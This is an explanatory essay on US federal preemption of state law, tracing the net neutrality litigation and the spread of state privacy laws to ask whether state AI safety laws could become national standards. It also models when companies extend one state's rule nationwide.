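# What the State Net Neutrality and Data Privacy Preemption Fights Predict for AI

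## What does it mean for one state's law to become a national rule?

In the United States, a company with customers in every state has to obey federal law and the laws of all fifty states. States often legislate on a new technology before Congress does. A state law protects that state's own residents, but occasionally one state's rule ends up governing how an industry treats people everywhere. In 2018, California passed a net neutrality law and a consumer privacy law that raised this possibility. State safety laws for the most capable AI models have since raised it again.

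Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or favour particular traffic. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its own net neutrality rules and, in the same order, barred states from writing replacements, but California passed one anyway. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's blanket ban on state rules in 2019, and California's law remains in force.

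The California Consumer Privacy Act gave the state's residents rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, including the right to delete it and stop its sale. Congress has never passed an equivalent, but other states have. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, which give consumers rights over personal data across most industries. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined the list in 2026.

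California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set by statute. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws weeks before several of them took effect on January 1, 2026, as Schmidt recounts in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. Members of Congress have since drafted competing federal bills.

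### How federal law displaces state law

All of these fights involve preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms it takes.

In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. For instance, when Congress loosened federal control of airlines in 1978, it also barred states from making rules on airline rates, routes or services.

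Field preemption needs no such clause. It applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so strong, that a court concludes Congress left the states no room to regulate. Even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is then invalid. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that federal immigration law displaced a Pennsylvania statute requiring foreigners to register with the state and carry an identification card, because Congress had already created a complete registration system.

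Conflict preemption arises when a state law and a federal law cannot operate together. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade the sale of any avocado with more than 7 percent oil, and a state forbade the sale of any with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both, and the state law would give way. Courts also find a conflict when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. That test is looser, and the Court has warned judges against a "freewheeling judicial inquiry" into mere tension between state law and federal aims. Judges sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

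Preemption also comes in degrees. A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws standing, while a federal ceiling sets a limit that states may not exceed. The federal pesticide statute contains both. It allows states to restrict the sale and use of a pesticide more tightly than federal law does, as long as they permit nothing that federal law prohibits. But it forbids any state labeling or packaging requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal one. If a state already has a stricter rule, a federal floor leaves that rule in place and raises protection elsewhere, while a ceiling at the same level overrides it.

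Drafters who want a floor usually write a savings clause, a provision that limits a statute's preemptive effect (Duke University, 2022). How well it works depends on its exact wording and sometimes on the judges. The federal car safety statute has a savings clause for lawsuits under state common law, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court in effect found a ceiling that Congress had not written down. It held that federal law displaced a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among a "variety and mix" of restraints.

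Congress can also limit preemption by subject and by time. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would displace state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the bill would leave in place state laws of general application and state rules on how people use AI systems once they are on the market.

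The power to preempt state law also depends on which part of the federal government is acting. Congress has the widest power, but *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites Supreme Court doctrine that Congress may not simply forbid the states to legislate in a field. It has to pair the ban with a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. *Stepping In* (Linebaugh and Holmes, 2021) attributes the FCC's 2019 court defeat to this limit. The agency had reclassified broadband as a service outside its primary regulatory power, and the court reasoned that it had thereby lost the power to keep the states out. A president acting alone has even less power. The law firm Benesch concludes that an executive order cannot preempt state law, at least not directly.

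### Three routes from one state to the country

The claim that California "sets the national standard" can mean three things. Companies may apply the California rule to all their customers even though no federal law requires it, which makes the rule a de facto national standard. Other legislatures may enact laws modelled on California's. Or Congress may either adopt the state's rule for everyone or replace it with a different one.

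A company can choose to follow one state's law nationwide, but it can stop without anyone's permission, and customers in states without such a law have no statutory right to the same treatment. If another state copies the law, companies must comply until that state's legislature repeals it, but the copy covers only that state's residents and may differ from the original. A federal statute covers everyone but may leave some people worse off than before. For example, Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required food producers to label genetically modified products. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred state labelling requirements and replaced them with a far weaker national standard.

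One route can also lead to another. Once a company has paid to comply with the strictest rule, it has reason to want its competitors bound by it too. And once enough states have passed slightly different laws, industry starts asking Congress for a single one, as CCIA does when it complains of a "growing patchwork" of privacy statutes. But no route guarantees another, though evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of the rest.

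### Why companies might follow the strictest state

The political scientist David Vogel gave the first of these routes its usual name, the California effect, in the 1990s. He noticed cases, most notably car emissions, in which standards became stricter. Many critics of free trade at the time expected the opposite, a race to the bottom in which governments cut standards to attract business. California's emissions standards were strict, but its market was too big to abandon, and a manufacturer that had to meet them could save money by building all its cars to the same specification.

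Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union. *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argued that EU rules spread around the world through markets alone, without treaties or coercion. A later version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), lists five necessary conditions for this to happen.

For its rules to spread beyond its borders, a jurisdiction needs a market that is large relative to a company's alternatives. EU rules on recyclable car parts had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, but changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did. The jurisdiction also needs expert staff and the power to impose serious penalties. It must prefer strict rules, because the laxer of two rules never spreads this way. Finally, it has to regulate something that cannot leave. A high corporate tax drives companies out because capital can move, but a product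 safety rule does not, because it applies to sales to consumers, who stay where they live.

The last condition is non-divisibility, which means the company cannot, or would rather not, keep different standards in different places. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead even though America had approved it, because two companies cannot merge in one market and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. Often it is cost, as when Dow chose to make all its chemicals to the European standard rather than run separate production. The effect disappears where splitting costs little. Film distributors long sold DVDs with regional codes, carmakers fit different technology for different emission rules, and no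 multinational pays its highest national minimum wage everywhere. Bradford also warns, in a point that applies to anything online, that being forced into a single standard gives companies a reason to invent ways of dividing their products.

California meets the first four conditions fairly comfortably on consumer matters, and it has an agency dedicated to privacy. Its capacity to regulate AI is more doubtful, since Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to find it far easier than the states to hire people who can evaluate advanced models. Mobility could matter as well. A rule on sales in the state applies wherever the company is located, but a rule on training models there could push the training elsewhere. The cases differ mostly, though, in whether companies can follow one set of rules in California and another in other states.

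### The splitting condition

Bradford's test compares the benefits of a single standard with the benefits of using laxer rules where they exist. For a rule that protects a state's residents, it comes down to a short inequality. A company applies the strict rule everywhere when

S + P > R

where S is the yearly cost of treating the state's residents separately, P is the expected penalty for mistaking some of them for outsiders, and R is the revenue the company would lose by extending the rule to everyone else.

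In an example with invented numbers, a website has 50 million American users, 6 million of them in the only state that lets people opt out of the sale of their data. Each user's data earns $2 a year, and one user in ten would opt out. Offering that choice to the other 44 million would cost $8.8 million a year (R). Sorting visitors by location costs $1.5 million (S). The sorting fails for 3 percent of the state's residents, perhaps because they are travelling, so 180,000 people never get the choice, and 18,000 of them would have used it. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove 2026) puts typical fines at $5,000 to $10,000 per violation. At $5,000, the company's exposure is $90 million. If the state has a 2 percent chance each year of finding out and collecting, the expected penalty (P) is $1.8 million. S and P total $3.3 million, less than the $8.8 million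 cost of offering the choice nationally, so the company splits, offering it only in the state that requires it.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented figures, per year | One strict state, weak enforcement | One strict state, stronger enforcement | Strict states hold half the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in strict states | 6 million | 6 million | 25 million |
| Chance of paying the penalty | 2% | 10% | 2% |
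| S | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| P | $1.8 million | $9.0 million | $7.5 million |
| S + P | $3.3 million | $10.5 million | $9.0 million |
| R | $8.8 million | $8.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Company's choice | Split | Same rule everywhere | Same rule everywhere |

In the last column, splitting costs the company more than it saves because more states have copied the law, which leaves less revenue to protect outside them and more residents to misclassify. Enforcement is no tougher than in the other columns. Copying can therefore produce a de facto national standard that the first state could not have produced alone. But if regulators settle for a tenth of the statutory maximum, as they might, P shrinks tenfold and the company goes back to splitting in every column.

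Some companies appear to comply with state privacy laws only in the states that require it. Several of these laws oblige websites to honour Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells each site a user visits not to sell or share their data. Senator Ron Wyden complained in August 2026 that many businesses ignore the signal when a visitor's internet address seems to be outside the state, according to MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026). Residents would therefore lose this protection on those sites while travelling out of state.

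The difficulty of applying a rule in only one state varies widely across the three cases. A broadband company knows the street address of every home line it serves, while a website has to guess where its visitors are. A frontier framework is an AI developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. It cannot be limited to one state, because publishing it in California makes it available everywhere.

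### What would count as evidence

To test whether companies apply one state's rule nationwide, researchers can compare the same company's conduct in states with and without the law, before and after it took effect. They can compare states by visiting a website from IP addresses in different states. If a company adopted a practice nationwide when the law took effect, and the practice costs it money, that is strong evidence that it is applying the state's rule everywhere.

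Similar wording is some evidence that one state copied another's law, but not proof, since both legislatures may have drawn on a third source. Solove finds that every state privacy law defines personal data in the style of the EU's privacy regulation, so a resemblance between two state laws does not show that one came from the other. Timing, distinctive phrases borrowed from the earlier law, and sponsors who name their model are better evidence.

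The statistical evidence is mixed, and it suggests that a state can lead on one rule without being followed on another. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that export cars and parts to markets with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves, which is consistent with upward convergence. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) tested whether states also follow California in what they spend on reducing pollution overall, and found "at best a minor role for California" from 1977 to 1994.

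Federal action is the easiest to verify because there is a statute to read. A reader can check whether the statute sets a floor or a ceiling and how much of the state's rule it keeps.

Compliance is hardest to interpret when a company was already doing what the law requires. Bradford describes companies that would prefer another rule but comply because the alternative costs more. If a developer published a safety framework before any state required one, its continued publication is to be expected with or without the law, and is almost no evidence of the law's effect. The law may still matter by making it harder to stop, but its effect becomes visible only when a company wants to stop, or when a competitor that never followed the practice starts to.

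## Why could federal regulators not cancel state net neutrality laws?

Congress passed no net neutrality law during this fight. The FCC wrote rules in 2015, repealed them in 2018 while ordering states not to replace them, and wrote them again in 2024. To override state laws, it had to rely on powers Congress had given it in older statutes. The courts had to decide whether those powers were enough, which depended on which of two legal categories broadband belonged to.

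### One service, two legal categories

The Communications Act of 1934, which Congress overhauled in 1996, sorts communications services into types and gives the FCC different powers over each. A telecommunications service carries the customer's information for a fee, as a telephone line does, and falls under Title II of the Act. An information service lets customers store, retrieve or process information, and falls under Title I. The FCC has long treated the two categories as mutually exclusive.

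Title II providers are common carriers, so they must charge reasonable prices and may not discriminate unjustly among customers. The FCC can enforce these duties through detailed rules. It can also "forbear", or formally decline to apply a duty it considers unnecessary, and the Act then bars states from applying that duty too. The FCC has much less power under Title I. It can regulate a Title I service only where a rule helps it carry out a specific duty that Congress imposed elsewhere in the Act. Lawyers call this limited power ancillary authority.

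The FCC has moved broadband between Title I and Title II several times, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Mozilla Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2019). It put broadband over phone lines in Title II in 1998 and cable broadband in Title I in 2002. The Supreme Court accepted the 2002 choice in the *Brand X* case in 2005, because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. The FCC then tried to protect net neutrality while keeping broadband in Title I, but lost in court in 2010 and 2014 because it lacked authority. In 2015 it moved broadband to Title II and banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing some traffic) and paid prioritization (taking money to favour some traffic). A court upheld these rules in 2016.

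After President Trump's first election, the FCC's new majority moved broadband back to Title I and repealed the rules. It argued that utility-style regulation discouraged investment, and that antitrust law, market pressure and a duty to disclose network practices would protect users at lower cost.

### California's law and the federal ban

The FCC expected some states to reverse the repeal within their own borders, so its 2018 order included a passage it called the Preemption Directive. The directive overrode any state or local measure that would bring back a rule the agency had repealed or "decided to refrain from imposing", and any stricter state requirement on an aspect of broadband that the order addressed. The FCC wanted to spare providers a patchwork of state requirements.

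California passed its own law anyway, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September 2018. The law, SB 822, bars internet providers from blocking or throttling lawful traffic and from selling priority. The Ninth Circuit found in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) that SB 822 essentially codifies the FCC's 2015 rules and adds a disclosure duty similar to the one the FCC kept in 2018. The law applies only to broadband service for customers in California.

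California went further than the FCC had on zero-rating, the practice of exempting chosen apps or services from a customer's data cap. The FCC's 2015 rules left the agency to judge each zero-rating plan on its merits, while SB 822 bans some plans outright. State AG Report's *California's Net Neutrality Law Remains in Effect During Ongoing Challenge* includes the zero-rating of content in bundled streaming services among the banned practices. A provider may not accept payment from an app company to exempt its app, and it may not exempt only some services in a category. Suppose a customer with a 20-gigabyte monthly cap watches 15 gigabytes of video on the provider's own streaming service and another 15 on a rival's. If the provider exempts only its own service, only the rival's 15 gigabytes count against the cap, which gives the customer a reason to drop the rival. Under SB 822, the provider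 has to exempt all video streaming or none of it.

The Justice Department sued California on the day Brown signed the bill, and four trade associations for cable, wireless and other broadband companies brought a similar suit. Both sides agreed to pause the litigation until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the FCC's 2018 order. California held off enforcing the law until then. It was one of the states challenging the order.

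### Why each claim of authority failed

In October 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order, including the return to Title I, but struck down the Preemption Directive. Two of the three judges accepted the return to Title I reluctantly, because they thought *Brand X* bound them even though broadband had changed a great deal since 2005. The court also sent three matters back to the FCC, including the agency's failure to consider public safety.

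The preemption part of the opinion starts from *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it (edited reprint, Carolina Academic Press, 2020). The judges then looked for authority that could support the directive.

The judges first considered the FCC's express powers, which cover common carriers under Title II, radio transmissions under Title III and cable television under Title VI. None of these covered broadband, because the FCC had just removed it from Title II and it had never fallen under the other two. The FCC could not rely on its ancillary authority either, since that authority must serve a duty in one of the same three titles, and the FCC had not claimed to be using it.

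The agency relied instead on two theories. One was the "impossibility exception". The Communications Act leaves communications within a single state to that state, but courts have let the FCC regulate mixed traffic when nobody can separate the intrastate part from the interstate part. Internet traffic seems to fit that description well. The judges answered that the exception only settles whether a matter falls under federal or state jurisdiction. The FCC still needs statutory authority to regulate a federal matter, and it had none under Title I.

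The other theory was that federal law contains a policy of leaving information services unregulated. For this the FCC cited three provisions:

- The first declares it the policy of the United States to preserve a free market for the internet, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The court held that a statement of policy does not delegate any power.
- Another defines a telecommunications carrier and provides that the FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it offers telecommunications services. That restricts the agency, and the judges did not believe Congress would have hidden a power to override all fifty states in a list of definitions.
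- The last is the forbearance rule, which stops states from applying Title II duties that the FCC has waived. It has no application to a service outside Title II.

The FCC complained that this produced an odd result. If it had kept broadband in Title II and waived nearly every duty, the states would have had to accept the waivers. Because it had removed broadband from Title II entirely, they could write their own rules. The court replied that the agency could choose either title but could not combine the lighter regulation of Title I with the preemptive power of Title II. On this reading, the FCC could have regulated lightly and still bound the states to much of that policy, but only by keeping broadband under the utility law that the industry wanted to escape.

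Finally, the FCC argued that the directive did no more than ordinary conflict preemption would. But its own lawyer had agreed at oral argument that the directive swept more broadly. The court added that a judge can find a conflict only by comparing federal law with a particular state law, and no such state law was before it. It therefore declined to decide whether the rest of the 2018 order might displace a state statute that conflicted with it, so the broadband companies could still challenge SB 822 on that ground.

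### Judge Williams's dissent

The third judge, Stephen Williams, agreed that the FCC could return broadband to Title I but thought the majority had made doing so pointless. The FCC had found that nobody could divide internet traffic into state and interstate portions for regulation, and no one had contested this in court. If so, a provider facing one strict state might have to follow that state's rule in other states too, and in Williams's words, "the most draconian state policy trumps all else".

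Williams conceded that Congress had not expressly granted the FCC the authority it needed, but he found an implied grant in the agency's power to choose between the titles. He reasoned that Congress had left the key term, "offer", ambiguous, and so had trusted the FCC to decide whether broadband should face utility regulation at all. The forbearance rule, which requires states to relax their regulation when the FCC relaxes its own within Title II, was his best evidence of what Congress wanted. He found it hard to imagine a rational Congress dropping this requirement when the FCC relaxed regulation even further.

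Williams thought preemption protects a federal choice of regime, including a choice to have almost no rules, while the majority thought it protects federal regulation made under a power Congress granted. The majority also pointed out that the FCC had never offered Williams's theory, and courts judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave. Williams made a strong practical point that state laws could frustrate the FCC's aims. The majority did not really dispute this, but held that only Congress could address the problem. *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, a critique written for the Federalist Society, argues that the ruling upset a long-standing FCC practice of keeping states out of information services by leaving those services unregulated.

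### The California case

The suits over SB 822 resumed after the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Justice Department withdrew in early 2021, after President Biden took office, but the trade associations continued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law until trial. A federal district judge in Sacramento refused, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, upheld his decision in January 2022.

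The companies relied on the question left open in 2019, arguing that even without the directive, SB 822 conflicted with the policy behind the repeal. Their best precedent was *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978). Congress had given the Secretary of Transportation power to ban large oil tankers in Puget Sound, and the Secretary had chosen not to. The Supreme Court held that Washington State could not impose its own ban. A federal decision not to regulate can therefore preempt state law.

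The appeals court accepted that principle but held that it applies only when the federal agency could have regulated and chose not to. The Secretary still had power over tankers after making his choice. The FCC, however, had given up its power over net neutrality when it moved broadband to Title I, and its 2018 order acknowledged that it had no authority left to issue such rules. The case therefore resembled *Louisiana*, in which the FCC had tried to displace state accounting rules for telephone companies even though Congress had barred it from regulating that subject.

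The judges also had to distinguish a 1994 decision in which their court let the FCC override stricter state rules for local telephone companies that offered information services, even though the agency was acting under Title I. They explained that the FCC had adopted regulations in that case that the state rules would have defeated, whereas in 2018 it had adopted none on blocking or prioritization. The federal duty to disclose network practices made no difference, since requiring disclosure does not stop a state from requiring more.

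The court also rejected the companies' argument for field preemption, that only the federal government regulates interstate communications. It noted that SB 822 covers only service to customers in California, and that Maine, Nevada and Minnesota already had privacy laws for broadband providers. Congress had also written express bans on state regulation into several parts of the Communications Act, including a ban on state regulation of mobile service rates. Those bans would have been unnecessary if the whole subject were already closed to the states. The 1996 amendments also included a savings clause, under which they displace state law only where they expressly provide for it.

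The ruling was provisional because it concerned a preliminary injunction, and Judge Clifford Wallace warned in a concurrence that such appeals give the parties little guidance about the final result. But it rested on a question of law that a trial was unlikely to change. It also bound federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which had their own net neutrality laws (Congressional Research Service, *ACA Connects v. Bonta*, 2022).

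The companies asked the full court to rehear the case, and it refused in April 2022, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022). The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the request, argued in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) that the ruling contradicted the D.C. Circuit, which it read as holding that the 2018 order preempts conflicting state laws. That is a misreading, because the D.C. Circuit expressly declined to decide the point. The trade associations dropped their suit in May 2022, and SB 822 has stayed in force.

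### New York's price cap

New York then tested how far the same reasoning would go with its Affordable Broadband Act of 2021, which requires providers to sell low-income households a basic plan for no more than $15 a month or a 200-megabit-per-second plan for no more than $20. Providers with 20,000 or fewer households can seek an exemption. The law is more intrusive than a net neutrality rule because it regulates prices, which the FCC promised not to do even when it classified broadband under Title II in 2015.

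A federal district judge blocked the law in June 2021. New York accepted a final judgment against it so it could appeal at once. In April 2024, the Second Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024). The outcome was firmer than California's because the appeal was from a final judgment.

The trade associations first argued that federal law occupies the whole field of interstate communications, then narrowed the claim to the prices of interstate services. The majority responded that in the 1960s and 1970s, when cable television was a lightly regulated Title I service much as broadband is now, eleven states had laws or rules on cable rates. Cable companies challenged Nevada's, and the Supreme Court let it stand in 1970. When Congress later wanted to limit state control of cable prices, it passed a statute to do so. The majority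 also found that the court's older decision barring states from regulating telephone and telegraph companies did not apply, because those companies were common carriers under a dense set of federal duties. Title I contains no scheme of price regulation that could occupy the field.

On conflict preemption, the Second Circuit majority followed the D.C. and Ninth Circuits and answered a question that the 2019 ruling had left open. It reasoned that if an agency has no authority to displace state law expressly, its policy preferences cannot do so by implication. The majority ended by rebuking several of the plaintiffs for lobbying the FCC to put broadband in Title I so that the agency could not regulate them, then asking the court to save them from the foreseeable consequences.

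Judge Richard Sullivan, dissenting, thought that the court had no jurisdiction over the appeal and that the law was preempted in any case. His best argument relied on *Ray*, the tanker case. In his view the FCC "does have the power to regulate broadband", because it can return the service to Title II whenever it likes, as it did in 2015. Choosing not to was a decision that no such regulation was appropriate, and under *Ray* the states had to respect it. The majority answered that an agency picks one regime at a time and has only the powers that come with it. Still, Sullivan's description of the FCC's position was accurate in April 2024, when the agency had just returned broadband to Title II.

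### How the industry's next victory helped the states

On April 25, 2024, one day before the New York ruling, the FCC voted to return broadband to Title II and restore net neutrality rules, but it declined to regulate broadband prices. In an analysis published by the Free State Foundation (2024), a think tank that favours deregulation, the law professor Daniel Lyons argued that this forbearance preempted state price rules like New York's. He had a good case, because even the New York majority had accepted that the FCC can preempt conflicting state laws when it regulates under Title II.

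The restored rules, which consumer groups had wanted for years, therefore put New York's price cap at risk. But the broadband companies opposed Title II even if it could free them from the cap, and they were already suing to overturn the 2024 order.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts had relied on that practice each time they upheld one of the FCC's opposing classifications. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FCC's 2024 order before it could take effect. It struck the order down on January 2, 2025, in a case that the Ohio Telecom Association and other industry groups had brought.

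The Sixth Circuit judges interpreted the statute themselves. It defines an information service as one that offers a "capability" for, among other things, retrieving information by telecommunications. The court concluded that internet providers offer an information service because they let customers retrieve information stored on other people's computers. The FCC had argued that providers merely carry data that others create and store. The court found this view too narrow and contrasted broadband with a telephone call, in which the phone company only connects the speakers. It also ruled that the common-carrier rules do not apply to mobile broadband.

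The decision concerned federal power and did not rule on any state law, but it removed the best remaining argument against the state laws. Sullivan had reasoned that the FCC could always regulate broadband and was choosing not to. If the Sixth Circuit is right, the FCC has no such choice, so its inaction is not a decision that states must respect. Lyons's argument failed too, because there was no longer any forbearance under Title II. The reasoning of the California and New York cases now applies whichever party controls the FCC. The companies are free of federal utility regulation permanently, or nearly so, but the FCC can no longer protect them from state laws.

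This result may not be permanent. Another appeals court could read the statute differently if a future FCC tried again, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question since *Loper Bright*. Congress could also rewrite the statute's categories. Federal law still expressly bars states from regulating mobile rates, because that ban covers private mobile services as well as common carriers.

The trade associations asked the Supreme Court in 2024 to review the New York decision, and the New York State Telecommunications Association's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2024) answered the state's objections that October. The Court declined to hear the case in December, and New York began enforcing the price cap in January 2025. That August, public interest groups that had defended the FCC's rules announced that they would not appeal the Sixth Circuit's decision, partly because they believed state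 laws would survive it.

Federal officials have since turned to narrower tools. In September 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local permits and fees that slow the building of wired networks. It could do so because Congress has expressly told it to preempt local barriers to telecommunications service, though that power covers broadband only indirectly, through networks that also carry telephone traffic. That year the Commerce Department, which runs a $42 billion broadband construction programme, told states that they could not use their own laws to set the price of the low-cost plans that companies must offer in return for grants. Such conditions bind only the companies and states that take part, and they do not cancel the state laws.

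### One ban under five federal regimes

California's ban on selective zero-rating shows that the FCC's ability to cancel a state law depends much more on the source of the agency's power than on whether state and federal policy agree.

| Federal regime | Broadband's category | Federal position on zero-rating | Was California's ban preempted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 rules | Title II | Judged case by case | No ban existed yet, but the FCC could probably have preempted one |
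| 2018 repeal, until October 2019 | Title I | Allowed, as a benefit to consumers | The FCC's order said so, and California held off enforcement |
| After the D.C. Circuit's ruling | Title I | Allowed, as a benefit to consumers | No |
| 2024 rules, which never took effect | Title II | Judged case by case | No, but the FCC could have tried |
| Since January 2025 | Title I, by court decision | No federal rule | No |

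Under the 2015 rules, a state ban on zero-rating would have been legally vulnerable. The FCC had announced that it would preempt state obligations inconsistent with its own scheme, and it had deliberately chosen to judge zero-rating plans one at a time. A flat state ban would have taken that choice away, much as the lawsuit in *Geier* threatened the choice of restraints that federal regulators had wanted carmakers to have.

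The 2018 order was far more hostile to California's policy. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FCC had listed zero-rating among the innovative services that the old rules kept from consumers. California was therefore forbidding something that federal regulators wanted to encourage. If the FCC had still had power over the subject, that might well have counted as a conflict. The Ninth Circuit never examined the zero-rating provision separately, and its reasoning did not require it to. It wrote that without federal authority to preempt, "it does not much matter" whether SB 822 conflicts with the FCC's objectives.

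Federal and state policy moved closer again in 2024, when the FCC found that California's law largely matched its own rules. The agency saw no reason to preempt the law for the time being, but reserved the right to act if the state's enforcement conflicted with federal policy. California's zero-rating ban would then have depended on the FCC's continued tolerance. The Sixth Circuit ended that dependence in January 2025, and an FCC that opposes the ban now has no general power to preempt it.

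## Did California's net neutrality law change what internet providers do in other states?

California could enforce SB 822 from February 2021, when a federal judge in Sacramento refused to suspend it. The next month, AT&T ended a zero-rating programme nationwide and blamed the California law. No other change in a provider's conduct outside California is as clearly linked to SB 822, and AT&T's critics say the law did not require this one.

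### AT&T's sponsored data programme

AT&T launched the programme, Data Free TV, in late 2016. Wireless customers who bought its DirecTV video service, and later HBO Max, could stream it on their phones without using up their monthly data. Other companies could pay AT&T to exempt their apps too, which it called sponsored data. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who fought for the state net neutrality laws, gave an example in *How to Strengthen the Open Internet NPRM* (2024). A customer with a 3-gigabyte plan could watch AT&T's own video without limit but only nine minutes a day from anyone else. (Three gigabytes a month is 100 megabytes a day, which a stream of 1.5 megabits per second uses up in about nine minutes.)

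MediaPost's *AT&T To End 'Data Free TV'* reports that the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, told Congress in early 2017 that programmes such as Data Free TV violated net neutrality principles. His successor, Ajit Pai, closed the investigation and said the plans were popular, particularly with low-income customers, and Data Free TV ran for another four years.

On March 17, 2021, AT&T announced that it would end the programme, and a spokesperson said the last day would be March 25. AT&T argued in *Impact of California 'Net Neutrality' Law on Free Data Services* (2021) that "the Internet does not recognize state borders", so the law also affected customers outside California. The company also said that the structure of its network left it no choice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's net neutrality law*. Van Schewick called this false in *In a Win for the Open Internet, AT&T Stops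 Zero-Rating*, noting that customers could already turn sponsored data on or off in their account settings, so AT&T could have turned it off for Californians alone.

If AT&T was right, a carrier cannot follow different zero-rating rules in different states, so the strictest state's rule applies nationwide. Judge Williams had warned of this in his 2019 dissent, and the National Taxpayers Union (NTU) drew the same conclusion from AT&T's decision. If van Schewick was right, AT&T could have separated its California customers at little cost. In that case, it chose to apply California's rule elsewhere and could have brought the programme back in the other states at any time.

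Van Schewick has the better evidence. AT&T gave no technical explanation in its statement, whereas any customer could see the switch in the settings. AT&T would have had to decide how to treat a Nevadan visiting Los Angeles, but that looks more like a billing question than a network limit. The company also had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. In the same statement, it called state-by-state regulation "unworkable" and asked Congress for a federal law, and taking a free perk away from customers in every state helped make that case.

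### Other zero-rating offers and video throttling

In 2016, Verizon launched a similar scheme called FreeBee, which let companies pay for the data that Verizon customers used on their services (Fortune, 2016). In a 2024 filing, van Schewick credited the California law with ending both AT&T's and Verizon's zero-rating in California, without any enforcement action. She did not say what Verizon did in other states, so its case is evidence only of the law's effect in California.

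According to the Benton Institute, two providers also told the Department of Veterans Affairs that the law could force them to end free data for its telehealth app. Brookings thought the free data seemed at first sight to break the law, but noted that van Schewick disagreed. Such a warning is better evidence of lobbying than of any change in the providers' service.

Throttling is a harder test, because carriers were already slowing video before any state passed a net neutrality law. Researchers at Northeastern University built an app called Wehe, which replays a copy of a service's traffic and detects whether the carrier gives it less bandwidth than other traffic. Wehe (2018) drew on 719,417 tests by more than 100,000 users around the world and found that nearly every American mobile carrier throttled at least one video service. T-Mobile let Netflix run at full speed for the first 7 megabytes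 before slowing it, slowed YouTube from the start, and did not slow Vimeo at all. Some of these differences may be accidental, since carriers cannot always recognise a video app after its makers change it, as Fortune (2019) explained.

Every carrier that throttled after the federal repeal took effect on June 11, 2018 had also throttled before it, when the FCC still banned the practice. Northeastern University reported that a larger round of more than a million tests, run on over 126,000 smartphones in 2018 and 2019, found AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon all throttling YouTube.

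Those measurements predate the enforcement of SB 822. No published study appears to have compared throttling inside and outside California since then, although Wehe's records could probably support one because the researchers mapped where users were throttled. The best later evidence is a remark in van Schewick's 2024 filing that all providers were throttling video on mobile plans, with no exception for California. If she is right, SB 822's ban on throttling had not ended the practice after three years even in California, while its ban on selective zero-rating worked at once. A likely reason is that carriers have to advertise a zero-rating offer to benefit from it, whereas few customers can tell why a video is blurry.

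California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 822. Anita Taff-Rice (2022), in *Net Neutrality gets green light, but so far no enforcement in sight*, thought one likely reason was that consumers harmed by a violation must wait for the attorney general to act. In 2024 the attorney general and other states reached a $10.25 million settlement with large wireless carriers, but California's complaints relied on its false advertising and unfair competition laws, according to the Daily Journal's *$10M settlement proposed after investigation into cell company marketing practices* (2024). Van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, argues that such laws work mostly by deterrence, because providers that expect to be punished comply before a regulator steps in. Deterrence would help explain why zero-rating ended, but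 not why throttling continued.

### How many states passed their own rules

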